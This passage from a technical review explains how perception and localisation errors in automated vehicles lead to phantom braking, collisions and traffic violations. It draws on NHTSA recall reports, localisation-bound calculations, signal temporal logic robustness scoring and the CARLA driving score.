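NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Complaints also rose and fell with publicity, so the counts are a poor guide to how often the braking occurred. The agency said that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

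Other investigations did find crashes. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) covers robotaxis run by Cruise, owned by General Motors, and NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) covers Zoox's robotaxis. Two others concern automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars. NHTSA's *False Automatic Emergency Braking* (2019) covers the Nissan Rogue, and NHTSA later investigated the same complaint in two Honda models.

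| System | Reports | Crashes | Injury incidents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla driver assistance | 25,900 incidents | 0 | 0 | Closed June 2026, no action |
| Cruise robotaxis | 7,632 hard-braking events | 10 | 4 | Closed August 2024 after a recall |
| Zoox vehicles | 4 collisions | 4 | 3 | Closed March 2025 after a recall |
| Nissan Rogue emergency braking | 843 complaints | 14 | 5 | Petition granted September 2019, evaluation PE19-010 opened |
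| Honda CR-V and Accord emergency braking | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 47 | 93 | Upgraded to engineering analysis EA24002 |

The rows can't be used to compare crash rates. The Cruise figure, for instance, includes every event above a set deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. The contrast between Tesla and the two emergency-braking systems is still striking, and harder braking may explain part of it. In July 2026 American Honda offered new software for some of the Honda cars because programming problems could cause unexpected deceleration (*Product Update*, 2026).

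These records also mix phantoms with other errors. Zoox described two crashes from April 2024 in which a motorcycle struck one of its test vehicles from behind. In Las Vegas, the vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it as the motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes approached quickly from behind, and the vehicle braked because its software wrongly predicted a collision. Both the cyclist and the motorcyclist were real, and the software's error was in assessing the danger they posed.

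Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) gives three causes of unexpected braking when another road user approaches quickly from behind. The software could mispredict that road user's path, the sensors could lose precision at very short range, or the vehicle could react wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. Only the third cause could include a phantom object ahead of the vehicle. Cruise also told NHTSA that, by its own analysis, its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do.

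The people injured were mainly those with little protection. All four Zoox collisions and the four Cruise crashes that caused injuries involved what NHTSA calls a vulnerable road user, a group that includes cyclists and motorcyclists.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stopped car at 15 m/s, and the detector's confidence score for the car rises from 0.20 at 40 m to 0.35 at 25 m. With a threshold of 0.35, the car enters the object list at 25 m and the ego vehicle must brake at 5.5 m/s². With a threshold of 0.20, the car enters at 40 m, and braking at 3.2 m/s² is enough. A lower threshold misses fewer real objects but also admits more phantoms, such as a reflection on another street that scores 0.25.

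The best setting depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a detected object is real, C_miss the harm from driving into a real object, and C_phantom the harm from braking for nothing. Driving on costs p × C_miss on average, and braking costs (1 − p) × C_phantom, so braking is the better choice when

p > C_phantom / (C_phantom + C_miss)

If a collision is 50 times as bad as an unneeded stop, the vehicle should brake whenever p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. With a motorcycle close behind, an unneeded stop might be ten times as harmful, which would raise the break-even point to 10/60, or about 17%. A fixed threshold in the detector cannot adjust for the traffic behind.

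Confidence scores are also not reliable probabilities. Kaul and colleagues ran all their detectors with a threshold of 0.1 and warn that this strikes a different balance between misses and phantoms for each, because the detectors' scores are calibrated differently. On cars in nuScenes, the lidar-based CenterPoint produced 3,554 missed tracks and 40,172 phantom tracks. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, produced 3,865 missed tracks (9% more) and 3,440 phantom tracks (91% fewer). Calibration may account for part of this difference, but a second sensor can plausibly reduce phantoms without adding many misses, because a reflection that causes a false lidar detection often has no matching object in the camera image. The counts also include some real objects detected in the wrong place. If a box lies more than 2 m from the car it represents, the scoring rule can record both a miss and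 a phantom.

Later stages make the same trade-off. The tracker waits for several detections, and Uber's system suppressed braking for one second. Both measures filter out false alarms but delay the response to real objects.

### Wrong speed

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s, and a car 30 m ahead is moving at 5 m/s. The closing speed is 10 m/s. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the required deceleration is

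10² / (2 × (30 − 10 × 0.3)) = 100/54, or about 1.9 m/s²

If perception estimates the car's speed as 10 m/s, the planner uses a closing speed of 5 m/s and computes a deceleration of 25/57, or about 0.4 m/s². The ego vehicle barely slows, even though the car is on the object list with the correct position and label.

| Perceived speed of the car ahead | Closing speed used | Deceleration computed |
|---|---|---|
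| 0 m/s | 15 m/s | 4.4 m/s² |
| 5 m/s (correct) | 10 m/s | 1.9 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 5 m/s | 0.4 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 0 m/s | None |

The longer the speed error lasts, the harder the ego vehicle must brake once perception corrects it. If the vehicle brakes at 0.4 m/s² for one second before the correction, it then needs about 3.1 m/s² after a further 0.3-second delay. If the correction takes two seconds, it needs nearly 8 m/s². These figures are somewhat too high for a planner that keeps recalculating from the shrinking gap, because it would brake a little harder before the correction, but the required braking still rises steeply.

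An error of 5 m/s is large. Even MonoDIS, the early camera-based detector with the poor velocity score, was wrong by only about 1.5 m/s on average. Overestimating the speed of the car ahead by that much would reduce the computed deceleration from 1.9 to 1.3 m/s², which later braking can easily make up. But the error can be larger than average when the car ahead brakes, because a tracker smooths its speed estimates over several frames, which makes them lag. If the car slows at 4 m/s² and the estimate lags by half a second, the estimate is 2 m/s too high just when the ego vehicle needs to respond.

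On 23 March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a bus after wrongly estimating its motion. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), an articulated bus (two sections joined by a flexible coupling) pulled out from a stop in front of the robotaxi, and its rear section then hid the front section from view. As the bus slowed down, the software wrongly treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. The robotaxi braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls*. Cruise classed this as a prediction error, and the sensors may have measured the visible rear section correctly. The effect on the planner was the same as if the bus's speed had been overestimated.

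A speed error is harmless when the gap is so large that neither the true nor the perceived speed requires braking, or when the object is leaving the ego vehicle's path. Underestimating the speed of the car ahead makes the ego vehicle brake too hard, which creates the same risk for following vehicles as braking for a phantom object. For traffic crossing or approaching the ego vehicle's path, underestimating speed can instead make the ego vehicle less cautious than it should be. For example, it may turn across oncoming traffic because it judges the gap to be larger than it is.

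### Wrong heading or class

Prediction software uses an object's heading to predict where it will go. Suppose a car in the next lane is driving parallel to the ego vehicle at 15 m/s, but its perceived heading is 5 degrees towards the ego vehicle's lane. If prediction follows that heading, the car appears to drift sideways at 15 × sin 5°, or 1.3 m/s. After two seconds its predicted position is 2.6 m to the side, most of a lane's width, and the ego vehicle brakes for a lane change that isn't happening. If the car is changing lanes at a 5-degree angle and the error makes it look parallel, the ego vehicle fails to make room. Software that combines heading with the lane map and past positions is less sensitive to such errors.

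A correctly measured heading can still mislead, because a vehicle usually travels roughly the way it points but may not when it is being towed. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi approached from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions occurred at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes them to a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion and does not report a wrong measurement.

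The object's class determines which kinds of movement the software predicts. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system predicted no movement when it labelled the object "other". If a system labels a cyclist as a pedestrian and assumes a walking speed of 1.5 m/s when the rider is moving at 5 m/s, the predicted position is 7 m wrong after two seconds. Class also contributed to the San Francisco bus collision, although the label was correct. According to The Robot Report, the robotaxi had classified the bus as articulated and therefore predicted that its rear section would follow the path predicted for the front.

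A wrong class makes little difference when it leads to the same prediction as the correct one. Mistaking a van in the lane ahead for a car rarely changes the braking decision if the measured size, position and speed are right. A wrong heading is usually harmless for a parked car, as long as the software detects that the car is stationary and the rotated bounding box doesn't extend into the ego vehicle's path.

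### Wrong distance

Distance errors of the same size have different consequences depending on their direction. Suppose a stopped car is 25 m ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 15 m/s, and the planner brakes just hard enough to avoid contact. With the correct distance, the ego vehicle brakes at 5.5 m/s². If perception underestimates the distance by 5 m, the vehicle brakes at 7.3 m/s² and stops 5 m short of the car. If perception overestimates it by 5 m, the vehicle brakes at 4.4 m/s² and hits the car at 6.6 m/s (24 km/h), unless a later measurement corrects the error.

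If the planner instead aims to stop 5 m short of the car, it can absorb an overestimate of up to 5 m, though an error that large leaves no margin for others. Underestimating distance is also a risk, since harder braking endangers following vehicles. It could even prevent a stop in a design like Autoware's obstacle-stop module, which cancels any stop that would need more than a set deceleration. With a limit of 6 m/s², the module would stop for the car at its true distance but cancel the stop if the car seemed 5 m closer, leaving the emergency-braking check to respond.

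According to Oboril and colleagues, overestimating the distance to the car ahead matters if the minimum safe distance lies between the real distance and the perceived one. If the minimum safe distance is 40 m, perceiving a car at 80 m when it is at 60 m changes nothing, because both distances are safe. Perceiving it at 45 m when it is at 35 m hides the need to brake, although the error is half as large.

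Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, used this asymmetry to modify the training of SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model, so that errors on the side of an object nearest the ego vehicle counted for more. SparseDrive's collision rate fell by nearly 30%. The same kind of training also improved the ordinary accuracy of the separate detectors they tested, so better perception in general may explain part of the fall.

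## Errors in the vehicle's own position

A localisation error can make a vehicle drive out of its lane even when its object list is perfect, because the planner takes its path from the map. The error does not change the measured gap to a car ahead, which comes directly from the sensors.

### How the position estimates are combined

Localisation systems combine several sources of position data because each source fails in different places. According to Autoware's documentation, plain satellite positioning has an error of about 10 m, nearly the width of three motorway lanes. Real-time kinematic (RTK) correction signals reduce this to about 10 cm, but tunnels and buildings can block the satellite signals.

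An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, and software adds up these measurements to track the vehicle's movement. Small sensor errors add up too. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 m/s² makes the estimated position wrong by 2.5 cm after one second and by 2.5 m after ten. Matching the lidar scan to a stored map stops this drift, as long as the road still looks like the map.

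The Kalman filter that combines these sources predicts the position from the inertial data, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = σp² / (σp² + σm²)

The fraction of the measured correction that the software applies to its position estimate is K = σp²/(σp² + σm²), where σp is the expected error of the prediction and σm is that of the measurement. Suppose σp is 0.2 m, σm is 0.1 m, and the lidar match places the vehicle 0.5 m to the left of the prediction. K is then 0.04/0.05, or 0.8, and the estimate moves 0.4 m to the left. If the match is wrong, most of its error enters the estimate. With a σm of 0.6 m, K would be only 0.1 and the estimate would move 0.05 m. A wrong match therefore does the most harm when the software also underestimates the match's uncertainty.

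### Repaved roads, mown verges and trucks alongside

Motorways have few features for lidar to match. On some stretches, lane markings provide the only texture and terrain the only shape, according to Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) in *Robust Localization for Autonomous Vehicles in Highway Scenes*. They developed a localisation system for Bot Auto's automated trucks. It uses satellites only to find its starting position, because gaps in RTK and mobile coverage made satellite positioning fail sporadically.

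The software predicts the truck's position 100 times a second from inertial data and corrects it 10 times a second using lidar. For each correction, it scores 8,000 candidate positions and headings against two maps. One map stores the shape of the surroundings in 0.8 m cubes, and the other stores how brightly each 12.5 cm square of road reflects the laser. The spread of the best candidates gives the uncertainty for the Kalman filter.

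Repaving can move the lane markings, which causes errors in the brightness match but doesn't affect the shape match. Mowing the verge can make the surface measured by the lidar a metre lower, which disturbs only the shape match. When other trucks drive on both sides, they block much of the lidar's view and make the shape match uncertain, but the truck can still determine its own sideways position from the markings.

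Cheng and colleagues compared their system with Apollo and Autoware on recordings covering 163 km. A system failed a recording if its error exceeded 20 cm sideways, 50 cm lengthways or 0.3 degrees in heading.

| Type of recording | Apollo failed | Autoware failed | Bot Auto failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban roads | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Typical motorway | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Repaving | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
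| Changed terrain | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Trucks blocking the view | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

On typical motorways, Apollo's root-mean-square error was 7 cm sideways and 11 cm lengthways, but its largest errors were 95 cm lengthways and 1.5 degrees in heading. Autoware's largest errors were 25 cm lengthways and 0.27 degrees in heading. Apollo relies mainly on brightness, which may explain its failures on these roads.

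The comparison favours Bot Auto's system somewhat. Its developers chose the difficult recordings and excluded the rare cases in which shape and texture change together. They also update their maps daily, which not every operator can do. The failures are errors in estimated position on recorded drives, and the study doesn't report how many would have taken a truck out of its lane.

Closed-loop simulation has linked localisation errors to crashes. *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) presents DriveFuzz, a fuzzing tool that alters the route, weather, road users and slippery patches in a simulated drive. The tool checks for collisions and traffic violations, and prioritises scenarios that produce reckless driving. It found 17 new bugs in Autoware, two of them in localisation.

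One bug made Autoware lose its position under bridges. Kim and colleagues suspect that the lidar matching used latitude and longitude but ignored altitude, so it could not distinguish the road below from the road above. A second bug misplaced the vehicle during turns. Each bug led to collisions in some simulated drives and lane departures in others, and Autoware's developers confirmed both bugs. The researchers traced them by replaying the drives and checking the software layer by layer, though fault injection can separate localisation faults from detection faults more directly.

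### From a wrong position to a wrong manoeuvre

A localisation error most directly causes the vehicle to follow a displaced lane centre. If the vehicle is in the middle of its lane but localisation places it 0.4 m too far left, the controller steers right until the estimate matches the lane centre, and the vehicle ends up 0.4 m too far right. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes this mechanism and notes that less than half a metre can be enough to leave the lane. A car 2.1 m wide in a 3 m lane has 0.45 m to spare on each side.

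Late estimates can also disturb steering. In Bot Auto's road tests at 120 km/h, once the measured turning rate lagged by more than 100 milliseconds, the steering control had so little stability margin that small disturbances could make the truck oscillate. Cheng and colleagues reduced the lag by adding a second Kalman filter that used the steering and acceleration commands to predict the truck's response.

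A heading error rotates the detected objects around the ego vehicle relative to the map. The sideways shift grows with distance:

shift = distance × sin(heading error)

A heading error of 1 degree shifts the perceived position of an object 50 m ahead sideways by about 0.9 m. A car 1.85 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m motorway lane has just under 0.9 m on each side, so its edge would appear to touch the lane line. At 100 m the shift is 1.7 m, and a further sideways error of 0.1 m in the same direction would make the car's centre appear to be in the next lane. The prediction system may then extend the car's path along the wrong lane, for example down an exit that the car isn't taking. Cheng and colleagues set their limit at 0.3 degrees because larger errors could cause vehicles to be assigned to the wrong lanes.

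Heading errors can also delay braking. Suppose an ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and a pedestrian stands 50 m ahead, 0.5 m inside the lane. If a 1-degree heading error shifts the pedestrian's apparent position towards the pavement, they appear to be 0.4 m outside the lane. Unlike the shift from a sideways position error, this shift shrinks as the vehicle approaches, and at about 29 m the pedestrian appears inside the lane. A planner that brakes only for people in the lane would then need a deceleration of nearly 5 m/s², compared with 2.5 m/s² at 50 m, allowing for the usual 0.3-second delay.

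An error in the vehicle's estimated position along the road puts map features such as stop lines in the wrong place relative to the vehicle. If the vehicle is 1 m further forward than its estimate, it stops 1 m beyond its intended stopping point. US stop lines are 0.3 to 0.6 m wide, so the front of the vehicle can end up past the line even though the planned stop was correct on the map. On a straight motorway, the same error usually has little effect.

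Some newer systems build their map while driving, using a neural network that starts from a stored map, and they also depend on localisation. *D2HDMap* (2026) notes that even small position or heading errors can misalign the stored map and make the new one much worse. Many such networks are trained without realistic localisation errors, and some are trained with small position errors but no heading errors.

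### From a safety target to an error bound

*Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) calculates how large the error in a vehicle's estimated position can safely be. The method comes from aviation, where engineers set an alert limit, the largest position error that is still safe. The navigation system continuously estimates a protection level, the largest error it could currently have. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system should not rely on its position. The dangerous failure occurs when the true error exceeds the protection level, because the vehicle then acts on a wrong position without warning.

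Reid and colleagues start with a target of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile, close to the record of US commercial aviation per vehicle mile. They assume that one failure in 100 leads to a fatal crash, which allows 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile. They split this equally between the vehicle's hardware and the driving system, so each is allowed 10⁻⁸. Localisation gets only a tenth of the driving system's share, 10⁻⁹ per mile, because its errors pass into planning and control. At speeds of 10 to 85 mph, this corresponds to roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which matches the rate they give for ASIL D, the strictest safety level for car electronics.

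The next step is to find how much room a vehicle has in its lane. On a straight road, a vehicle of width v in a lane of width w has (w − v)/2 on each side. A bend leaves less room, because a straight vehicle cuts across the curve. If r is the radius of the bend and y the vehicle's length plus the allowed lengthways error at both ends, the usable width is

x = √((r + w/2)² − (y/2)²) + w/2 − r

and the sideways alert limit is (x − v)/2. The calculation uses a large passenger vehicle, 2.1 m wide and 5.8 m long. For a 3 m street with a 20 m bend, Reid and colleagues set the sideways and lengthways limits equal, because both matter in a right-angle turn. A limit of 0.33 m satisfies the formula. It makes y = 5.8 + 0.66 = 6.46 m and x about 2.76 m, which leaves 0.33 m on each side. On a straight street of the same width, the vehicle would have 0.45 m.

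Heading errors use up part of this room, because they swing the ends of the vehicle sideways. The remaining sideways bound is approximately

sideways bound = alert limit − (half the vehicle's length + lengthways bound + vertical bound) × angular error in radians

Reid and colleagues allow an angular error of 0.5 degrees (0.0087 radians) on local streets, so the bound is 0.33 − (2.9 + 0.29 + 1.40) × 0.0087, or 0.29 m. On motorways, the alert limit is 0.72 m and the allowed angular error is 1.5 degrees, so the bound is 0.57 m.

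| Requirement for a large passenger vehicle | Local streets | Motorways |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways bound | 0.29 m | 0.57 m |
| Lengthways bound | 0.29 m | 1.40 m |
| Vertical bound | 1.40 m | 1.30 m |
| Heading bound | 0.50° | 1.50° |
| Sideways error in 95% of readings | 0.10 m or less | 0.20 m or less |

The vertical bound keeps the vehicle from confusing stacked roads, as Autoware did under bridges in the DriveFuzz tests. The last row assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, in which the one-in-100-million error is about 2.9 times the 95% error. The motorway recordings cast doubt on this assumption, because Apollo's largest lengthways error was nearly nine times its root-mean-square error, which would almost never happen with a normal distribution. A system's everyday accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of the rare errors that the target is meant to limit.

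Test driving cannot confirm the target either. Bot Auto's trucks have covered more than a million kilometres, but a million kilometres at 100 km/h is only 10,000 hours of driving. For driver-assistance systems, *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses the same approach with a looser target of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour.

The bounds also assume that the controller follows its path perfectly. Kigotho and Rife point out in *Comparison of Rectangular and Elliptical Alert Limits for Lane-Keeping Applications* that any steering error reduces the margin left for position error. On a straight 3 m street, a steering error of 0.2 m cuts that margin from 0.45 m to 0.25 m. The bounds are too strict in another way, because they allow for the largest sideways and lengthways errors occurring together. Kigotho and Rife replaced the rectangle of allowed errors with an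 ellipse, which let them allow up to twice the lengthways error on narrow roads.

The bounds are designed to keep the ego vehicle in its lane, but a vehicle that meets them can still misplace other vehicles. A heading error at the motorway bound of 1.5 degrees would shift the estimated position of a car 100 m ahead by 2.6 m, enough to put it in the wrong lane. An error at Bot Auto's limit of 0.3 degrees would shift it by 0.5 m.

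### Bounds that depend on the traffic

Leaving the lane by 0.3 m is much more dangerous beside a truck than beside an empty hard shoulder. Kusari and Saha (2023), in *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles*, object that fixed bounds on position error don't account for this difference. They also argue that the bounds are too restrictive for real driving, in which vehicles regularly leave their lane to avoid obstacles. This argument is weaker, because a vehicle that leaves its lane on purpose still needs an accurate position estimate.

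They propose a penalty that starts at the lane boundary and rises with the distance x beyond it:

penalty = 1 − e^(−(x/λ)^k)

The values of λ and k depend on the speed limit and the type of boundary. At a speed limit of 35 m/s, their ranges give λ = 2 and k = 5 at the outer edge of the road, and λ = 1 and k = 0.5 at a boundary with another lane. A vehicle 0.5 m over the line gets a penalty of about 0.001 at the outer edge and 0.51 next to another lane. The penalty is also multiplied by the ratio of a set maximum gap in the adjacent lane to the actual gap. If the actual gap is half the maximum, the penalty next to another lane doubles to about 1.

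A further factor, for bends, is the road's actual radius divided by the smallest radius allowed at that speed. This raises the penalty as the road gets straighter, whereas Reid and colleagues found that bends leave less room. Kusari and Saha did no driving experiments and don't connect the penalty to a failure rate. Their method also relies on perception to measure the gap, so a missed car in the next lane would make a dangerous deviation look acceptable. Their first objection still holds. A practical system could keep a fixed bound as a minimum standard and use the traffic situation to decide how urgently to respond.

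### Detecting a wrong position

According to *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), research on monitoring position errors has spread from aviation to other sensors in recent years. For road vehicles, lane markings offer one independent check. Shen and colleagues compare the vehicle's distance from the lane centre according to localisation with the distance that a camera measures. Their software adds up the disagreement over time:

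S = max(0, previous S + |difference| − b)

The allowance b keeps ordinary noise from building up in S. Suppose b is 0.2 m, the alarm sounds when S exceeds 2 m, and the two distances differ by 0.6 m. S then grows by 0.4 m per frame and triggers the alarm after six frames, or 0.3 seconds at 20 frames a second. The vehicle then stops in its lane, guided by a mix of both sources, with less weight on the one showing larger deviations.

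Shen and colleagues tested this check against false satellite signals, which can cause errors even in a fused position estimate. In 562 recorded traces, the check detected every attack before the vehicle would have touched the lane boundary, and it raised no false alarms. It doesn't work where lane markings are missing, as they are at many intersections. It could also raise a false alarm where markings have recently been moved and the stored map still shows the old lanes.

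Pony.ai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022) describes a crash caused by a false alarm about a vehicle's position. On 28 October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle was driving in Fremont, California, when a diagnostic check wrongly flagged a tiny rounding error as a mismatch in the vehicle's location. The position was correct, but the check shut down the driving system. Less than 2.5 seconds later, the vehicle hit a street sign on the median. Nobody was injured, and the company corrected the code that evening. Unlike the in-lane stop that Shen and colleagues designed, the shutdown left a moving vehicle with no system to steer or brake it.

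## Misread signals, signs and lanes, and the traffic rules they break

A vehicle can break a traffic rule without coming near anyone. Suppose the ego vehicle drives through a red light at 15 m/s because its perception system misclassifies the light as green. If the intersection is 20 m wide and the vehicle is 5 m long, it takes 25/15, or about 1.7 seconds, to cross. If cars on the other road arrive at random, one every 10 seconds on average, the chance that none arrives in that time is e^(−0.17), or about 84%. A test that records only collisions would miss most such violations on a quiet road.

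### How a misreading becomes a violation

To obey a traffic light, driving software must identify the light's colour and the lanes it controls. Autoware's map stores the position of each light and the lanes it controls. Autoware uses the vehicle's estimated position to calculate where the light should appear in the camera image, and a neural network classifies the colour in that region.

Low sun, a blocked view or a faulty lamp can make the network misclassify the colour of a traffic light. A brief error does little harm if the vehicle is waiting at the light. A vehicle 2 m short of the stop line that accelerates at 1.5 m/s² takes 1.6 seconds to reach the line, and a false green lasting 0.3 seconds moves it only 7 cm. But a vehicle approaching at 15 m/s needs at least 18.6 m to stop, as in the example of the stopped car, so the false green must end while the vehicle is still at least that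 far from the line.

The software can also read the colour correctly but apply it to the wrong lane. For example, the ego vehicle may be waiting at a red arrow in a left-turn lane when the light for traffic going straight turns green. If the software matches the green light to the turn lane, the vehicle turns on red. A heading error can cause this mistake from a distance by shifting the search region sideways, sometimes far enough to cover the neighbouring light.

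US school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. If perception gets the bus's position, size and speed right but misses the stop arm, the detection scores mAP and NDS stay the same, but the planner treats the bus as an ordinary vehicle that it may pass.

Misread lane markings can also lead a vehicle to break traffic rules. If the perception system classifies a double yellow line as a broken one, the planner may move into the opposing lane. If it misses a turn arrow, the vehicle may drive straight on from a turn-only lane. A stored map can supply the correct marking, but the map may be out of date after repainting or during roadworks, and the software then has to choose between the map and the camera.

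The same violation can come from an error in perception or in planning. Waymo recalled its robotaxis in July 2026 because they could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), this could happen because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

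Similar incidents continued in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight cases of Waymo vehicles entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. Waymo stopped all freeway trips and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November. The other recall concerned vehicles that didn't stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to.

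### Turning a rule into a number

To find violations automatically, engineers turn each traffic rule into a formula that a computer can check against a recorded drive. Many use signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (2004). An STL formula combines conditions on measured quantities with operators for time, such as G, which means "at all times".

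Take the rule "do not cross the stop line while the light is red". Let d be the distance from the vehicle's front bumper to the stop line, positive before the line and negative beyond it. The simplest formula is

G(red → d > 0)

The arrow means "implies", so the vehicle must be short of the line whenever the light is red. But the formula also flags a driver who crossed on green and is still in the intersection when the light changes. Adding a condition b, which is true if the vehicle had not yet crossed when the light last turned red, corrects this:

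G((red ∧ b) → d > 0)

The symbol ∧ means "and". Checking the formula gives only true or false. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010), describe how to calculate a robustness value, which is positive if the vehicle obeyed the rule and negative if it broke it. The calculation works as follows:

- The condition d > 0 has the value d.
- A yes-or-no condition such as "red" has the value +∞ when true and −∞ when false.
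- "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "A implies B" means "not A, or B".
- G takes the smallest value over the whole drive.

While the light is red and b is true, the implication has the value max(−∞, d), which is d. At all other times its value is +∞. The robustness of the drive is therefore the smallest value that d takes while the light is red and b is true.

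Suppose the light turns red when the ego vehicle is 40 m from the stop line and travelling at 15 m/s. In drive A, perception classifies the light correctly, and after the usual 0.3-second delay the vehicle brakes at 3.36 m/s². In drive B, perception classifies the light as green for the first 1.5 seconds, and after the same delay the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s². In drive C, perception classifies the light as green throughout, and the vehicle keeps its speed.

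| Seconds after the light turns red | d in drive A | d in drive B | d in drive C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 m | 40 m | 40 m |
| 1 | 25.8 m | 25 m | 25 m |
| 2 | 14.9 m | 10.2 m | 10 m |
| 3 | 7.2 m | 0.8 m | −5 m |
| 4 | 3.0 m | −1.1 m | −20 m |
| 5 | 2.0 m | −1.1 m | −35 m |
| Robustness over these 5 seconds | +2.0 m | −1.1 m | −35 m |

Drive A obeys the rule with 2 m to spare, which is enough to allow for a 1 m error in the vehicle's position along the road. Drive B breaks the rule by 1.1 m, probably without endangering anyone. In drive C, the robustness value keeps falling for as long as the light stays red, so its size depends partly on signal timing. Whether a robustness value is positive or negative is therefore easier to interpret than its size, especially when comparing different rules.

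Traffic laws also have exceptions. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right on red after stopping, and the formula above would wrongly flag that turn as a violation. A usable formula has to include each exception that applies where the vehicle drives.

### Judging the drive by the true state of the world

The robustness calculation must use the true colour of the light and the vehicle's true position. In drive C, the worst of the three, the vehicle's own log shows a green light throughout, so the condition "red" is never true and the robustness calculated from the log is +∞, a perfect result. Position errors can also hide a violation. If localisation places the vehicle 0.5 m short of the line when it is actually 0.5 m past it, the log shows a legal stop.

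A simulator records the true state of every light and vehicle, so researchers can apply the traffic rule directly. On real roads, investigators need a separate record, such as the signal controller's log or footage from a roadside camera, and its clock must agree closely with the vehicle's. At 15 m/s, a mismatch of 0.1 seconds shifts the vehicle's recorded position by 1.5 m relative to the signal change, which can make a legal crossing look like a violation or hide a real one.

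### Searching for ways to break the law

Robustness values also help testers search for violations, because they show whether a change to a scenario has brought the vehicle closer to breaking a rule. If moving a parked truck reduces the value from +2 m to +0.3 m, a fuzzing tool can keep that change and vary the scenario further. A test that returned only "obeyed" for both truck positions would not show which one was closer to a violation.

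In *LawBreaker* (2022), Sun, Poskitt and colleagues applied this idea to China's traffic laws, which they wrote in a language based on STL. They then used a fuzzer to search for different ways Apollo could break them. Because a single law can contain several conditions, the fuzzer tried to cover as many kinds of violation as possible instead of finding the same one repeatedly. It found 14 violations, and 173 of its test cases caused accidents. Earlier tools had mostly checked whether the vehicle reached its destination without a collision, a test that drives B and C could both pass.

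Writing the formulas by hand takes time and legal knowledge. In *TARGET*, Deng, Yao and colleagues (2023) used a large language model to turn traffic rules into test scenarios. This speeds up the work, but a mistranslated rule can make a lawful drive look like a violation, or the reverse.

The LawBreaker group later worked on preventing violations as well as finding them. *REDriver* (2024) checks Apollo's planned trajectory against the formulas while the vehicle drives, and alters the trajectory if a violation is likely. *FixDrive* (2025) uses a language model to analyse records of violations and near misses, then writes new driving instructions for similar situations.

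Such safeguards can correct a planner that ignores a red light. They are much less useful against misreadings, because on the road they depend on perception. In drive C, a safeguard that received the same false green would not correct the planned trajectory.

### The CARLA Driving Score

The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems tested in the open-source simulator CARLA, combines rule-breaking and progress in one number. Its original formula for a route is

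driving score = percentage of the route completed × P

P starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a fixed penalty.

| Infraction | Penalty factor |
|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |

A vehicle that completes its route but runs two red lights and a stop sign scores 39.2 (100 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8). One that completes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50. The second drive ranks higher, although most people would consider it far worse.

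The formula can be used to estimate how misreadings affect the score. Suppose a route has 10 red lights, perception has a 5% chance of misreading each one, and every misreading causes the vehicle to run the light. Each light then multiplies the expected score by 1 − 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.985. After ten lights, the expected score is about 86 if the vehicle completes the route and does nothing else wrong.

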